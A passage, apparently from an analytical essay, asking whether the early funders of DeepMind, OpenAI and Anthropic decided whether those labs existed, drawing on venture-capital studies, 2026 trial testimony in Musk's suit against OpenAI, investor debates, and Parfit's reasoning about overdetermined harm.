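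For a worried investor, this means that each investor is easier to replace when money is plentiful. Howell found the same pattern with grants, whose effect on venture capital was about five points smaller when the number of venture deals rose by a typical amount. Across cities, however, the effect was larger where venture capital was more plentiful, which Howell called a puzzle. But investors as a group are harder to replace in a boom, because many of the additional companies would not have found money in a quieter year. By the figures in the table, an active quarter produced about 21 companies that later went public, compared with 12 for a less active one. Investors in a boom are thus much like the lab's twelve backers, any one of whom could leave without changing anything.

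More recent work suggests companies started in booms are also less stable employers. Bai (2025), in *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market*, found that surges in local venture capital increased hiring by start-ups, but jobs created in hotter markets ended sooner. Workers in those jobs were also more likely to have left venture-backed companies altogether within two years. If AI is similar, some of the researchers a new lab hires during a boom will soon be available for rivals to hire again.

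### How far the results apply to AI labs

Anthropic's first large round, at $124 million, was more than 20 times the average first round in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's data and more than 800 times a Phase 1 grant. Some newer labs have raised far more at the start. Far fewer people can replace an investor who offers $50 million than one who offers $150,000, so q is higher for a lab.

First money makes less difference to an AI lab when its founders have strong reputations. Howell's grants helped companies whose technology investors could not yet judge, and the effect was largest for the youngest companies and for immature technologies such as solar power. Researchers who have already built a leading model elsewhere need less help convincing investors. Their lab would be more like the 44 companies that interested at least 35 members of Tech Coast Angels. Kerr and colleagues excluded those companies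 because they were so much more popular than the rest, so the estimate of one half does not cover companies like them.

When a lab began also matters. Investors who knew little about AI and doubted that anyone could build a general form of it would have been in much the same position as investors considering an untested wave-power generator. A famous founder in a hot market can raise money more easily, so a single value of q for all AI labs would be misleading.

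Even so, the start-up evidence suggests that ordinary companies on the edge of rejection have closer to a 50% chance of finding another backer. A famous founder's chances could be far better and still be well below the 99.95% required in the earlier invented example.

The grants also suggest that the size of an investment is a poor guide to whether it was decisive. If a company raised $10 million after a $150,000 grant, the grant would make up less than 2% of its funding, yet the company might not have raised any of the $10 million without the tests the grant paid for. For an AI lab, the equivalent would be the money that paid for the first result that persuaded larger investors, even if that sum was tiny compared with what they later invested.

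## Did the first backers of DeepMind and OpenAI decide whether those labs existed?

DeepMind and OpenAI both started when few investors would pay for research into general AI. Outsiders know about DeepMind's first money mostly from its founders' recollections. Much more is public about OpenAI's, because Musk sued the company in 2024 and the trial in spring 2026 produced private messages and sworn testimony about who had paid for what.

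### DeepMind in 2010

In 2010, Demis Hassabis had only a research plan to offer investors. One early backer, David Gammon, would invest only after Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had pitched to Gammon's wife and three sons, according to Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, which retells parts of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the lab. That December, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind, which suggests that the founders had no second offer. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that "there was no plan B" and that nobody else was crazy enough to invest. That overlooks Gammon, and Hassabis told Mallaby that he couldn't have got the lab off the ground without Gammon.

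Nobody has published a list of the investors who turned Hassabis down, and he may have stopped looking once he had Thiel's money. Still, he pitched to a fourteen-year-old, so he probably had few alternatives. The first money was probably decisive, at least in that DeepMind would have started much later without it. Jaan Tallinn's fund invested only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Habryka's point about introductions is better supported, since Hassabis met Thiel at a San Francisco conference for AI enthusiasts.

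By 2013, DeepMind could only just replace an investor who backed out. It was raising $65 million when Founders Fund went back on a promise of $10 million, and Hassabis found another investor so late that the company nearly missed payroll. Google, Facebook and Musk then all tried to buy DeepMind, and Google paid about $650 million for it in early 2014. Three years earlier, nearly half the company had sold for less than 0.5% of that amount.

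### A rival to Google

Google's purchase of DeepMind gave Musk a reason to start another lab. Hassabis had turned down Musk's own offer, pointing out that Musk didn't have the computers to run DeepMind. In Mallaby's account, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, suggested to Musk in 2015 that they build a rival. But Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) reports that Musk told the court the idea and the name were his own. He said the lab grew out of an argument with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. In testimony covered by The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), he said that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time and that "there was no counterbalance."

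Whoever first thought of OpenAI, it began as a response to Google and DeepMind. So if Thiel's $2.3 million was decisive for DeepMind, it was also one of the causes of OpenAI. In this case the rivals' response, R in the founding formula, included the creation of a new rival.

### What Musk promised and what he paid

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. In a 2015 email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Musk urged them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless", and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." That December, OpenAI publicly announced a total of $1 billion from a group of backers that included Altman, Thiel, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud division. OpenAI said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. The $1 billion was the total for the whole group, though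 people often call it Musk's pledge.

Musk gave OpenAI a small fraction of $1 billion. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked him repeatedly whether he had given anywhere near that amount. "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," Musk answered, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He conceded in court that he had been mistaken when he wrote on X in 2023 that the figure was $100 million. In 2024, OpenAI put his contributions at just under $45 million and those of other donors at more than $90 million.

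The shortfall damaged Musk's credibility, but it is weak evidence about whether the lab needed him, because OpenAI did not need $1 billion to open. In July 2017, a year and a half after the launch, it had 55 employees and 600 of the specialised chips that train AI models. In an email published by OpenAI (2024), its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, estimated that 5,000 chips would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for the next year. Musk's $38 million was large compared with those costs. He gave it between December 2015 and May 2017, when, as *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) puts it, OpenAI was "primarily funded by Musk". But he exaggerated when he told the court that he had provided all of the initial funding, because Altman put in $3.75 million at the start.

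The unpaid part of the promise may have mattered too. A researcher thinking of leaving Google for a new non-profit has to consider whether it will still be paying salaries in three years. A rich man's offer to cover any gap gives some reassurance, even if he never has to pay, and the founders could not easily have got the same from a dozen smaller donors.

### His name and his contacts

When Savitt pressed him about the missing money, Musk replied that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and said, "Without me, it would not exist." His best example was Sutskever, whom he said he had recruited from Google while its founders, Page and Sergey Brin, kept trying to make him stay. Musk also said he was the only one at OpenAI whose calls Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, would answer.

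His colleagues confirmed some of this. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse, Brockman admitted that he could not have called Nadella himself, but said that Altman had also been working to obtain computing power. Brockman also said that Musk was "very polarizing" and that he attracted some candidates and put off others. Sutskever joined despite writing in a November 2015 text that the work would become very stressful and that, with Musk paying for it, it would be hard to stop. Musk was not the only person trying to persuade him. Altman and Brockman had already courted him and about nine others at a gathering in Napa.

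Altman gave the most striking support for Musk's claim. In February 2023, a year before the lawsuit, he texted Musk, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you", according to court documents quoted by Fortune (2026). Altman had good reason to flatter Musk, because he was trying to stop a powerful former ally from attacking the company in public. But he was also one of the few people who knew how the founding had gone. In court, where he had good reason to play down Musk's role, he still called him a "critical contributor", as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported.

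Musk's $38 million would have been easier to replace than his personal involvement. Altman and Brockman had planned a $100 million lab, and Altman and Hoffman were rich enough to start a small one. Altman testified that he eventually gave more than $20 million in cash. It seems more likely than not that some non-profit AI lab would have started without Musk, perhaps a year later. It is much less certain that the lab would have hired Sutskever, and without him it would have had a smaller chance of reaching the frontier. Musk may therefore have affected f, the chance that the lab reaches the frontier, as well as q, the chance that it would never have started without Musk.

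### What happened when Musk stopped paying

We can't test whether OpenAI would have been founded in 2015 without Musk. The closest thing to an experiment in the history of these labs is what happened after he withdrew two years later.

In 2017 OpenAI's founders decided that they would need billions of dollars for computing and began to plan a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and initial control of the board. His quarterly donations of $5 million stopped that year, and after the talks collapsed in September he wrote that he would give nothing more until the others committed to the non-profit. Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries and running costs. In a November memo quoted by PC Gamer, Brockman wrote that they "always have the option to quit" and listed winding down the non-profit as one sad outcome.

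Altman testified that OpenAI then had a very small budget and very little cash left. It aimed to raise $100 million for 2018 and raised just under $50 million, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). The main donors included Hoffman's foundation, the video game executive Gabe Newell, Amazon's cloud division and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

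OpenAI lost a donor who had been giving $20 million a year and raised two and a half times as much from other people the next year. In December 2018, Altman wrote to Musk that the lab had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. But at the 2026 trial, he said Musk's departure from the board in February 2018 had raised doubts about funding and about whether Musk might "take a vengeance on us". Altman had reason to sound confident when writing to a departing backer and abandoned when testifying before a jury, so the sums raised are better evidence than either statement. They suggest that by 2018 OpenAI could replace Musk's money, though only after a bad few months.

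The new donors' gifts are weaker evidence about 2015, because by the time they gave, OpenAI had a respected team and its software had beaten the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, in August 2017. Musk's early money had helped to pay for both, much as the Energy Department's first grants paid for persuasive tests.

The founders also turned down Musk's proposal to fold OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, with an immediate budget of $1 billion. Staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Brockman testified that he feared the research would become secret and end up serving Tesla's self-driving cars. The money would not have let the founders carry on with their plan, so it was not a real replacement for Musk's donations.

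The jury did not settle any of this, because its nine members decided on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not rule on the merits of his complaint that OpenAI had broken with its original non-profit structure. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that they also never reached the claim that Microsoft had helped in the alleged breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had tried to hire away its staff to build a rival. The judge accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Even a ruling on the merits would have concerned promises and enrichment, and the judge never asked the jury whether OpenAI could have started without him.

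### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

Open Philanthropy agreed to its $30 million grant in early 2017, while Musk was still funding OpenAI. The grant looked like extra money for a lab that a billionaire had promised to support, and Open Philanthropy cared more about the board seat. Musk stopped giving a few months later. The grant averaged $10 million a year, half of what he had been giving, and made up as much as a third of everything that donors other than Musk ever gave the non-profit.

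This money seems to have been harder to replace than it looked. OpenAI raised only half its target in 2018, so most donors willing to help had presumably already given. If the grant was paid in equal yearly amounts, $10 million of it arrived that year. That was about a fifth of the donations, and another charity would probably not have filled the gap.

Without the $30 million grant, OpenAI might have raised the money from investors. In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that the people he and Sutskever had been talking to had some appetite for donations and "very large appetite for investments". He was trying to persuade Musk that OpenAI had a future, so he may have overstated their interest. But OpenAI did open itself to investors in 2019, and it might have done so sooner without the grant. The grant's most likely effect was therefore to let the lab remain a pure non-profit for somewhat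 longer. It seems unlikely to have decided whether the lab survived, since the founders had Hoffman's help and, by the end of 2018, enough money for about two years.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when it made the grant, later discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, all else being equal, but thought it highly debatable whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He said much of the grant was about taking part in the lab's early decisions, not just boosting it. He also said OpenAI was probably much more interested in AI's risks than the company he guessed would have existed in its place.

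That last remark is the replacement argument again, applied to a lab instead of a donation. It needs more support than the usual version because it assumes both that somebody else would have built a similar company and that the company would have been less careful. By contrast, no replacement donor could have secured the board seat for Open Philanthropy. Another funder with $30 million might have used the seat differently or not asked for one.

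Effective altruists have also argued about the grant online. One defended it, arguing that its money had a tiny effect compared with the staff who came to OpenAI from the movement. He guessed that people with effective altruist or similar motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working there. The main harm he could imagine was that the grant had served as an endorsement and encouraged such people to join. Another participant replied that even a very slight push to the race between AI companies could outweigh the good the grant did.

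The guess about staff has no data behind it and is probably too high, because it doesn't obviously allow for the other researchers who would have taken those jobs. But even if the endorsement accounted for only a hundredth of the effect he guessed, it would have brought AI forward by between two and eleven days, far more than the nine hours at most that $100 million of scaling money bought in the earlier invented example. He added that most of these staff would have worked at OpenAI without the grant, so one hundredth is not an absurdly low share.

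### Microsoft's first billion

OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that early investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit, and that Microsoft said in July it would invest $1 billion.

In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, about why OpenAI, DeepMind and Google's own AI group were worth taking seriously. Scott wrote that he had at first been "highly dismissive" but became "very, very worried" when he compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's, according to Quartz. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the company's finance chief, with a note that it explained "why I want us to do this". The exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), became public through the US government's antitrust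 case against Google.

Microsoft's talks with OpenAI began before these emails, which Confino (2024) described as the start of Microsoft's investment in AI. Six months earlier, Altman had told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, and Nadella's note reads as if he had already made up his mind. The emails are good evidence of why Microsoft invested, but weaker evidence that it might easily have decided not to.

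Nadella told the court in 2026 that Microsoft had backed a lab no one else was willing to fund, GeekWire reported. Microsoft was a defendant, and it suited the company to look like a brave sponsor. Taken literally, the claim is false, because donors had given OpenAI about $50 million the year before Microsoft invested, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla was also an early investor. *'He wanted to be CEO'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Khosla linked his own large investment to the split with Musk.

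But none of those backers was offering anything like $1 billion. Altman testified that the for-profit arm's first fundraising kept the company going but raised far less than it wanted, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). In 2019, very few companies had both the money and the data centres to be a full replacement. Google was one, but OpenAI had set out to oppose it. Amazon is the most plausible candidate, since its cloud division had already donated and Amazon later invested, but whether it would have paid $1 billion in 2019 is a guess. OpenAI's chance of finding an equal partner within a year was perhaps no better than even.

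OpenAI would have survived for a while without one, given the two years of money that Altman had described, but it might not have stayed at the frontier. Sutskever had written in 2017 that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, and that a lab needed 10 to 100 times more computing power to compete than it had needed until recently. In December 2018, Musk put OpenAI's chance of remaining relevant next to Google at 0% without a dramatic change, and said that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. He had left to build a competitor, which gave him a motive to be pessimistic, but the founders who stayed also thought they needed billions. By Altman's account, Microsoft's investments, which had reached about $13 billion by early 2023, gave OpenAI enough computing power to build frontier models.

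If that is right, the $1 billion was neither founding capital nor ordinary scaling capital. OpenAI already existed, but the money may have decided whether it remained a serious competitor. A small change to the founding formula covers this case:

effect = q × (f₁ − f₀) × (L + R)

Here f₁ is the lab's chance of staying at the frontier with the money, f₀ is its chance without it, and the other terms are as before. Suppose q is 50%, Microsoft's money raised the chance from 20% to 80%, and a frontier lab's existence moves the frontier by six months. The expected effect is 30% of six months, or about 55 days. The ordinary scaling formula, with the industry spending $100 billion a year, would give less than two days for the same $1 billion. The industry was much smaller in 2019, which would raise the second figure, but the formula would still leave out the possibility that OpenAI might not have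 stayed at the frontier without the money.

Microsoft's later payments to OpenAI were probably easier to replace. By early 2023 Microsoft was targeting a $92 billion return on its investment, according to planning documents described in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), and a prospect like that attracts other investors. Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia have since backed OpenAI.

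The 55-day figure also depends on the assumption that Microsoft would have spent none of its first billion on AI if it had not invested the money in OpenAI. Scott was so worried about Google that Microsoft might well have spent it on its own models instead. Microsoft would have started from behind, so the same sum would probably have bought less progress, but any progress it did buy has to be subtracted from OpenAI's contribution.

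## Could Anthropic have been founded on other investors' money?

Dario Amodei was in a much stronger position to raise money in 2021 than Hassabis had been in 2010. He had been OpenAI's vice-president of research when it released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and several of the people who built GPT-3 left with him. OpenAI announced his departure at the end of December 2020, and five months later his new company had raised $124 million.

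When Anthropic announced this Series A, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor. It also named James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grant-making organisation. None of these investors was a venture capital firm. Amodei said they supported the company's mission and that he expected to concentrate on research for now.

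Tallinn and Moskovitz had both funded work on the dangers of AI for years. According to Remmelt Ellen, an organiser who opposes building general AI, Moskovitz invested on the advice of Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. So people who feared AI paid for much of the new lab. In 2025, Ellen and Tallinn argued online about whether anyone else would have funded it.

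### The argument between Tallinn and Ellen

Tallinn rejected the idea, usually implied by critics who ask why he invests in AI, that it would arrive much later without him. He wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. In most alternative worlds he could imagine, venture capitalists funded Anthropic from the start, as they had funded several other companies founded by people from OpenAI.

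Ellen replied that the founders would have had a harder time without Tallinn and Moskovitz. He added that Anthropic could have lost much of its support if the wider AI safety community had turned against the idea of another lab. Tallinn answered that the founders "certainly" would not have found it harder to set up the company or to raise the same sum, "perhaps even at a better valuation". As he understood it, they had not wanted venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. He conceded that pointing to sympathetic investors might have helped them recruit.

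Ellen then accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway. But Tallinn had not named any investors who were ready to take his place, and people close to Anthropic have since described its early fundraising very differently.

### What investors were paying for in 2021

Investors worldwide put more than $600 billion into start-ups in 2021, about twice as much as the year before. But interest in funding AI labs was less widespread than it later became.

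Tallinn's comparison with other companies from OpenAI is weaker than it sounds, because most of the big rounds came later.

| Company | Founders | First large round | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariant (robotics) | Mostly OpenAI researchers | $7 million | November 2017 |
| Anthropic | OpenAI researchers and managers | $124 million | May 2021 |
| Adept | A former OpenAI vice-president and two Google researchers | $65 million | April 2022 |
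| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI's former chief scientist and two others | $1 billion | September 2024 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI's former technology chief and colleagues | $2 billion | July 2025 |

The billion-dollar rounds came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed investors' minds about language models, so they are weak evidence of what Amodei could have raised in early 2021. The table's only entry from before Anthropic is a robotics company that raised $7 million.

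A better comparison is Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses. One of its founders had helped invent the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, while at Google. In September 2021, Cohere raised $40 million in a round led by Index Ventures, an ordinary venture capital firm. So at least one such firm was willing to back a language-model company that year, but Cohere had a plan to sell its models and raised only a third of what Anthropic did.

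Anthropic might have needed only about $40 million to get started, a third of what it raised from Tallinn and his fellow investors. Outside estimates of the computing cost of training GPT-3 ran from about $5 million to $12 million, and the new company was small. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted the Amodeis and at least nine other people from OpenAI. With $40 million, they could probably have paid themselves for two years and trained a model larger than GPT-3. To show that the investors were decisive, one would therefore have to show that nobody else would have offered even that much.

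### Refusals recalled five years later

Anjney Midha, an early investor in Anthropic, remembers fundraising as much harder. 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026) reports that 21 of 22 venture capitalists turned the company down. On another podcast, Latent Space's *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, Midha said that some investors refused because they had already backed OpenAI. Daniela Amodei similarly says in QOSHE's *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) that investors did not yet see AI as a "supersexy, exciting thing". The article describes the company as trying to raise hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021 with no product and no revenue.

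It is unclear which round the refusals Midha describes belong to. Podcast Digest's summary of the 20VC interview, *The Early Days of Anthropic & How 21 of 22 VCs Rejected It*, places them in the first round. In this version, most of the venture capitalists asked what GPT-3 was, and the founders cut their target from $500 million to $100 million. But the summary also credits the round to Sam Bankman-Fried, who invested in 2022, and to Amazon, which invested in 2023. OpenAI had very few venture investors in early 2021, so the refusals out of loyalty to OpenAI may also have come later.

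Still, if the founders did want several hundred million dollars in 2021 and settled for $124 million, that counts against Tallinn's view. A company that raises much less than it wants has usually run out of investors it finds acceptable. The founders may have been choosy, as Tallinn believed, and stopped when they had enough from people they trusted. In that case, they could have taken venture capital if he had declined to invest. But they wouldn't have had that option if venture capitalists had already turned them down.

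Later rounds give some support to Midha. Most of Anthropic's next round, the $580 million of scaling capital in 2022, came from Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency company, FTX, rather than venture firms. Even in 2023, Matt Murphy of the venture firm Menlo Ventures found Anthropic hard to fit into the usual rules. In an interview covered by the Chinese business site Huxiu (*Anthropic早期投资人马特·墨菲复盘零收入阶段投资，称多数大模型实验室难有好结局*, 2026), he said that Anthropic had no revenue when Menlo first invested at a valuation of more than $4 billion, and that the deal didn't properly belong in any of Menlo's funds. When Menlo later raised a special fund of more than $500 million to lead another round, he spent 30 to 45 days worrying that it would fail.

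Part of Murphy's difficulty was the price, though. A fund that is unwilling to pay $4 billion for a company without revenue might accept the same company at a small fraction of that price, which was available to investors in 2021.

The 21 refusals are also weaker evidence than they seem that the founders couldn't have raised the money elsewhere, because founders need only a few investors to agree. If each venture firm had an independent one-in-22 chance of saying yes, asking 30 more would have given the founders a 75% chance of at least one acceptance. The chances were not independent, because investors copy one another and many of them had the same doubts. A single yes might also have brought in only $10 million. But even when most investors don't understand a technology, it may be possible to find the two or three who do, and the founders were well placed to find them because they had built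 GPT-3.

### Who gains from each story

Everyone who has described this round has a reason to remember it in a particular way. Tallinn's defence of his investing depends on others having been willing to supply the money if he hadn't. Early investors usually like to be thought indispensable, so he gives up some credit by saying this, but the people he was writing to cared more about blame than about business acumen. His knowledge matters more than his motives, because he led the round and dealt with the founders directly, and may well have known who else wanted to invest. Semafor reported that he contacted Amodei as soon as he heard about the new company, and that he declined to say what they discussed.

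Midha has the opposite incentive, because his judgement looks better the more investors refused. He told Latent Space that his current fund had put a few hundred million dollars into Anthropic in 2026. He also uses the hardship as an example when he argues that labs with too much early money develop fragile cultures. Venture capitalists who invested after him also have good reason to stress the risk they took. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* reported that at least four venture firms were in line to make ten times their money or more when the company's shares began trading in November 2026.

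A list of the funding offers Anthropic received would be better evidence than any of these recollections. Without one, the best evidence is the speed of the round, the founders' record and the Cohere deal. These suggest that the company would probably have started in 2021 or soon after without its worried backers, perhaps with less money. Tallinn's "certainly" is too strong, particularly for the full $124 million.

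### What other investors would have changed

Sympathetic investors may have helped Anthropic in ways that another $124 million would not have. Tallinn told Hsu that AI leaders who acknowledge the risk of extinction seem more legitimate to their staff, many of whom understand that risk, and that dismissing it makes talented people harder to recruit. His investment in a new lab might reassure a worried researcher who is deciding whether to join.

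The founding team didn't need this reassurance, because the founders had worked together and left OpenAI as a group. It may have helped recruit later employees. The company had about 40 staff by its 2022 funding round, so it had hired roughly 30 more people in a year. Some of them would have joined for Amodei or the research, whoever the investors were. Ellen's point about the wider community matters more here than the investors' names. Respected people in AI safety recommended engineers to the company. If they had told engineers to stay away, Anthropic would have struggled to find 30 equally good people who cared about safety, and might have hired people who cared less.

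Other investors might also have wanted different things from Anthropic. A venture firm that leads a first large round normally takes a board seat, but Tallinn didn't want one. He told Hsu that it would have been a conflict of interest and interfered with his work for groups such as the Future of Life Institute. He argued instead for a seat for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at Open Philanthropy. A venture capitalist in Tallinn's position would probably have pressed the founders to sell a product sooner.

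Founding Anthropic on other investors' money might have had worse results. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. With impatient shareholders, Anthropic might have released Claude before ChatGPT came out and started the rush for chatbots itself. This is the strongest argument for Tallinn's wish to displace money from careless investors, but it applies only to Anthropic's early years, since by 2023 the company was taking billions of dollars from Amazon and selling its models widely.

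Tallinn's suggestion that the founders could have got a better valuation from venture capitalists is consistent with this. If he is right, they accepted a lower price for their shares to get investors who would leave them alone.

### The worry about proliferation

Tallinn was less sure of himself in 2023, when he worried that Anthropic's creation was "proliferation". If the company was certain to exist whether or not he invested, that worry was a reason to regret its founders' plans but not a reason to hesitate to invest.

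The two positions are consistent if he regretted only that the company was founded, without thinking he had caused it. But he has also said that he hesitated over whether to invest, and that he discussed it at the time with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. His main concern was that investing would signal approval. He wrote in 2025 that when he tried to imagine a world in which he had declined, it did not seem obviously better, though he allowed that the difference might still appear.

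His certainty about other investors may come partly from hindsight. In early 2021, it was much easier to imagine a famous founder failing to raise money than it was by 2025, when venture capitalists were offering billions to researchers with no product.

### If all the worried backers had refused

Ellen was asking about more than Tallinn's decision, because he thought it would have been better for the whole community to agree not to help another lab get started. Each backer may be replaceable even if the group is not, as in the earlier example of a lab that needs ten backers and has twelve.

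Derek Parfit discussed cases like this in the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Philosophers call his death overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Neither gunman made a difference to whether the man died, but Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. He argued that an act that makes nothing worse by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm.

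Parfit needed a rule for who belongs to such a group, since otherwise any passer-by could be added to the two gunmen. He chose the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have happened. That group includes both gunmen but not the passer-by.

Another of Parfit's cases leads to the opposite conclusion. Four people standing on a platform can use their weight to lift out a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. A fifth person is ready to take your place. Parfit thought you should save the ten because the miners will be rescued anyway, and this replacement reasoning is sound.

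The gunmen cannot use this defence, because only people who actually fired caused the death, and the man would have lived if both had held back. In the mine, the replacement is someone outside the group who would act only if you didn't. Investors can be in either position. If the only people willing to fund Anthropic were the ones who did, and they supplied more than it needed, they were like the gunmen, assuming that founding the lab was harmful. If venture capitalists were ready to invest instead, the lab would still have opened even if all the worried backers had refused, so by Parfit's test those backers would not together have caused it to exist.

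Suppose that five backers each put in about $25 million, and that the lab needed $40 million to open. (Nobody has published what each investor actually paid.) Any two of them could have funded the opening, so the lab would still have opened if three had refused. At least four would have had to refuse to prevent it. There are five possible groups of four, and each backer belongs to four of them, so it is hard to argue that any one backer had no part in the lab's opening.

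A lab that can start cheaply is therefore harder to stop by refusing to fund it, and easier for someone outside the group to fund. So joint refusal would have been less likely to stop Anthropic than the size of its first round suggests. Schmidt, who did not belong to the worried community, might have paid for a smaller version by himself.

Joint refusal could still have mattered much more than one person's. As a rough guess, suppose there was a 20% chance that Anthropic would never have started if all its worried backers had refused, and a 1% chance if only one had. With the six months of progress assumed in the earlier invented example, and with f set to 1 because Anthropic did reach the frontier, the group's effect is about five weeks and the single backer's is less than two days. An investor could be right that their own investment had little effect and still be part of a group whose combined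 effect was much larger.

Ellen acknowledged, however, that a community that refused to invest would have alienated Anthropic's founders and lost both its influence over their work and the profits. The plan also depends on enough people joining it. If a backer's only aim is to prevent the lab and they expect the others to invest, they gain nothing by refusing alone.

### Why Wei Dai refused

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency and decision theory, turned down an opportunity to invest in Anthropic, and the company raised its money without him. Anthropic could therefore do without one worried investor, but we can't infer from this what would have happened if Tallinn and Moskovitz had also refused.

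Tallinn brought up Dai's decision himself. He wrote that the criticism of his investing was fair under functional decision theory, which holds that people should choose as though they were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. He later explained that he used the term loosely, to mean thinking about policies and the people they would apply to rather than about single acts. He thought that he and Dai could plausibly belong to the same group.

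Dai did not accept the compliment, saying he was very confused about how to apply such theories in practice and mostly relied on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. Because people differ in their attitudes to risk, their ethical intuitions and their views of one another's intentions, he suspected that the group whose choices are correlated with any one person's is tiny, perhaps little more than copies of that person in other possible universes. His own case gives this some support, since he and Tallinn had similar fears and the same kind of offer, but only Tallinn invested.

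But the investors could have refused together without relying on an unusual decision theory. Tallinn said his policy was in practice correlated with Moskovitz's, and he talked to Yudkowsky and Soares before investing. People who take advice from the same few friends can influence one another by ordinary means. A few calls in early 2021 might have produced an agreement not to invest, or at least shown that no agreement was possible.

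Dai had different reasons for not investing. He didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans and its views on safety, or to be personally involved in something that he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said in the company's favour. These reasons apply even if a venture capitalist would have supplied the same money, because only Dai's own investment would have signalled his approval and given him a stake in the company's success.

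The replacement argument doesn't answer an objection of this kind, though an investor can still think the benefits outweigh it. Tallinn's policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that his giving rises with his wealth and is needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares do best. If a venture firm had bought his shares in 2021, the gains would have gone to its own investors. His policy therefore looks better the more replaceable his money was, because his investment would have done less to enlarge the lab while still directing the profits to AI safety.

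This policy has two problems. Tallinn admitted that shares in private companies are hard to sell, so the policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives before he can sell his. Other donors also hold Anthropic shares. *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist*, a LessWrong post about the investments of donors who care most about the far future, points out that a large fraction of their money is already in Anthropic. When the company does well, these donors all become richer at once, so each extra dollar is worth less to the causes they support.

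Someone later asked Dai whether he regretted missing a return of about 350 times his money. He said he didn't, partly because he had trouble finding people or projects to fund that he could trust not to do more harm than good. He gave Anthropic as an example of well-meaning people making things worse.

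## How have rivals changed their timing when a new lab appeared?

In the founding formula, R is how much further rivals move the frontier because a new lab exists. Rivals may release products sooner because they are afraid of coming second. They may also spend more, or copy methods that the newcomer has shown to work. Researchers may move between the labs and take ideas with them. Someone who distrusts the new lab, or learns from it that a small company can compete, may start another one.

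Launching an existing model three months sooner doesn't make the best models any better, so the launch by itself adds nothing to R. It can add to R later if the product attracts customers and investors whose money pays for better models.

### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022

In November 2022, OpenAI released a chatbot sooner than it had planned, according to a February 2023 *New York Times* column by Kevin Roose, reprinted in Picciano (2023), *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* Staff had spent the year preparing a new model, GPT-4, and a few chatbots based on it for release in early 2023. In mid-November, an executive told them to release a chatbot in two weeks, using an older model. ChatGPT came out thirteen days later, on 30 November.

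Roose's anonymous sources, who had inside knowledge of the company, said some executives worried that rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was out. The executives also thought an early release would bring in useful feedback.

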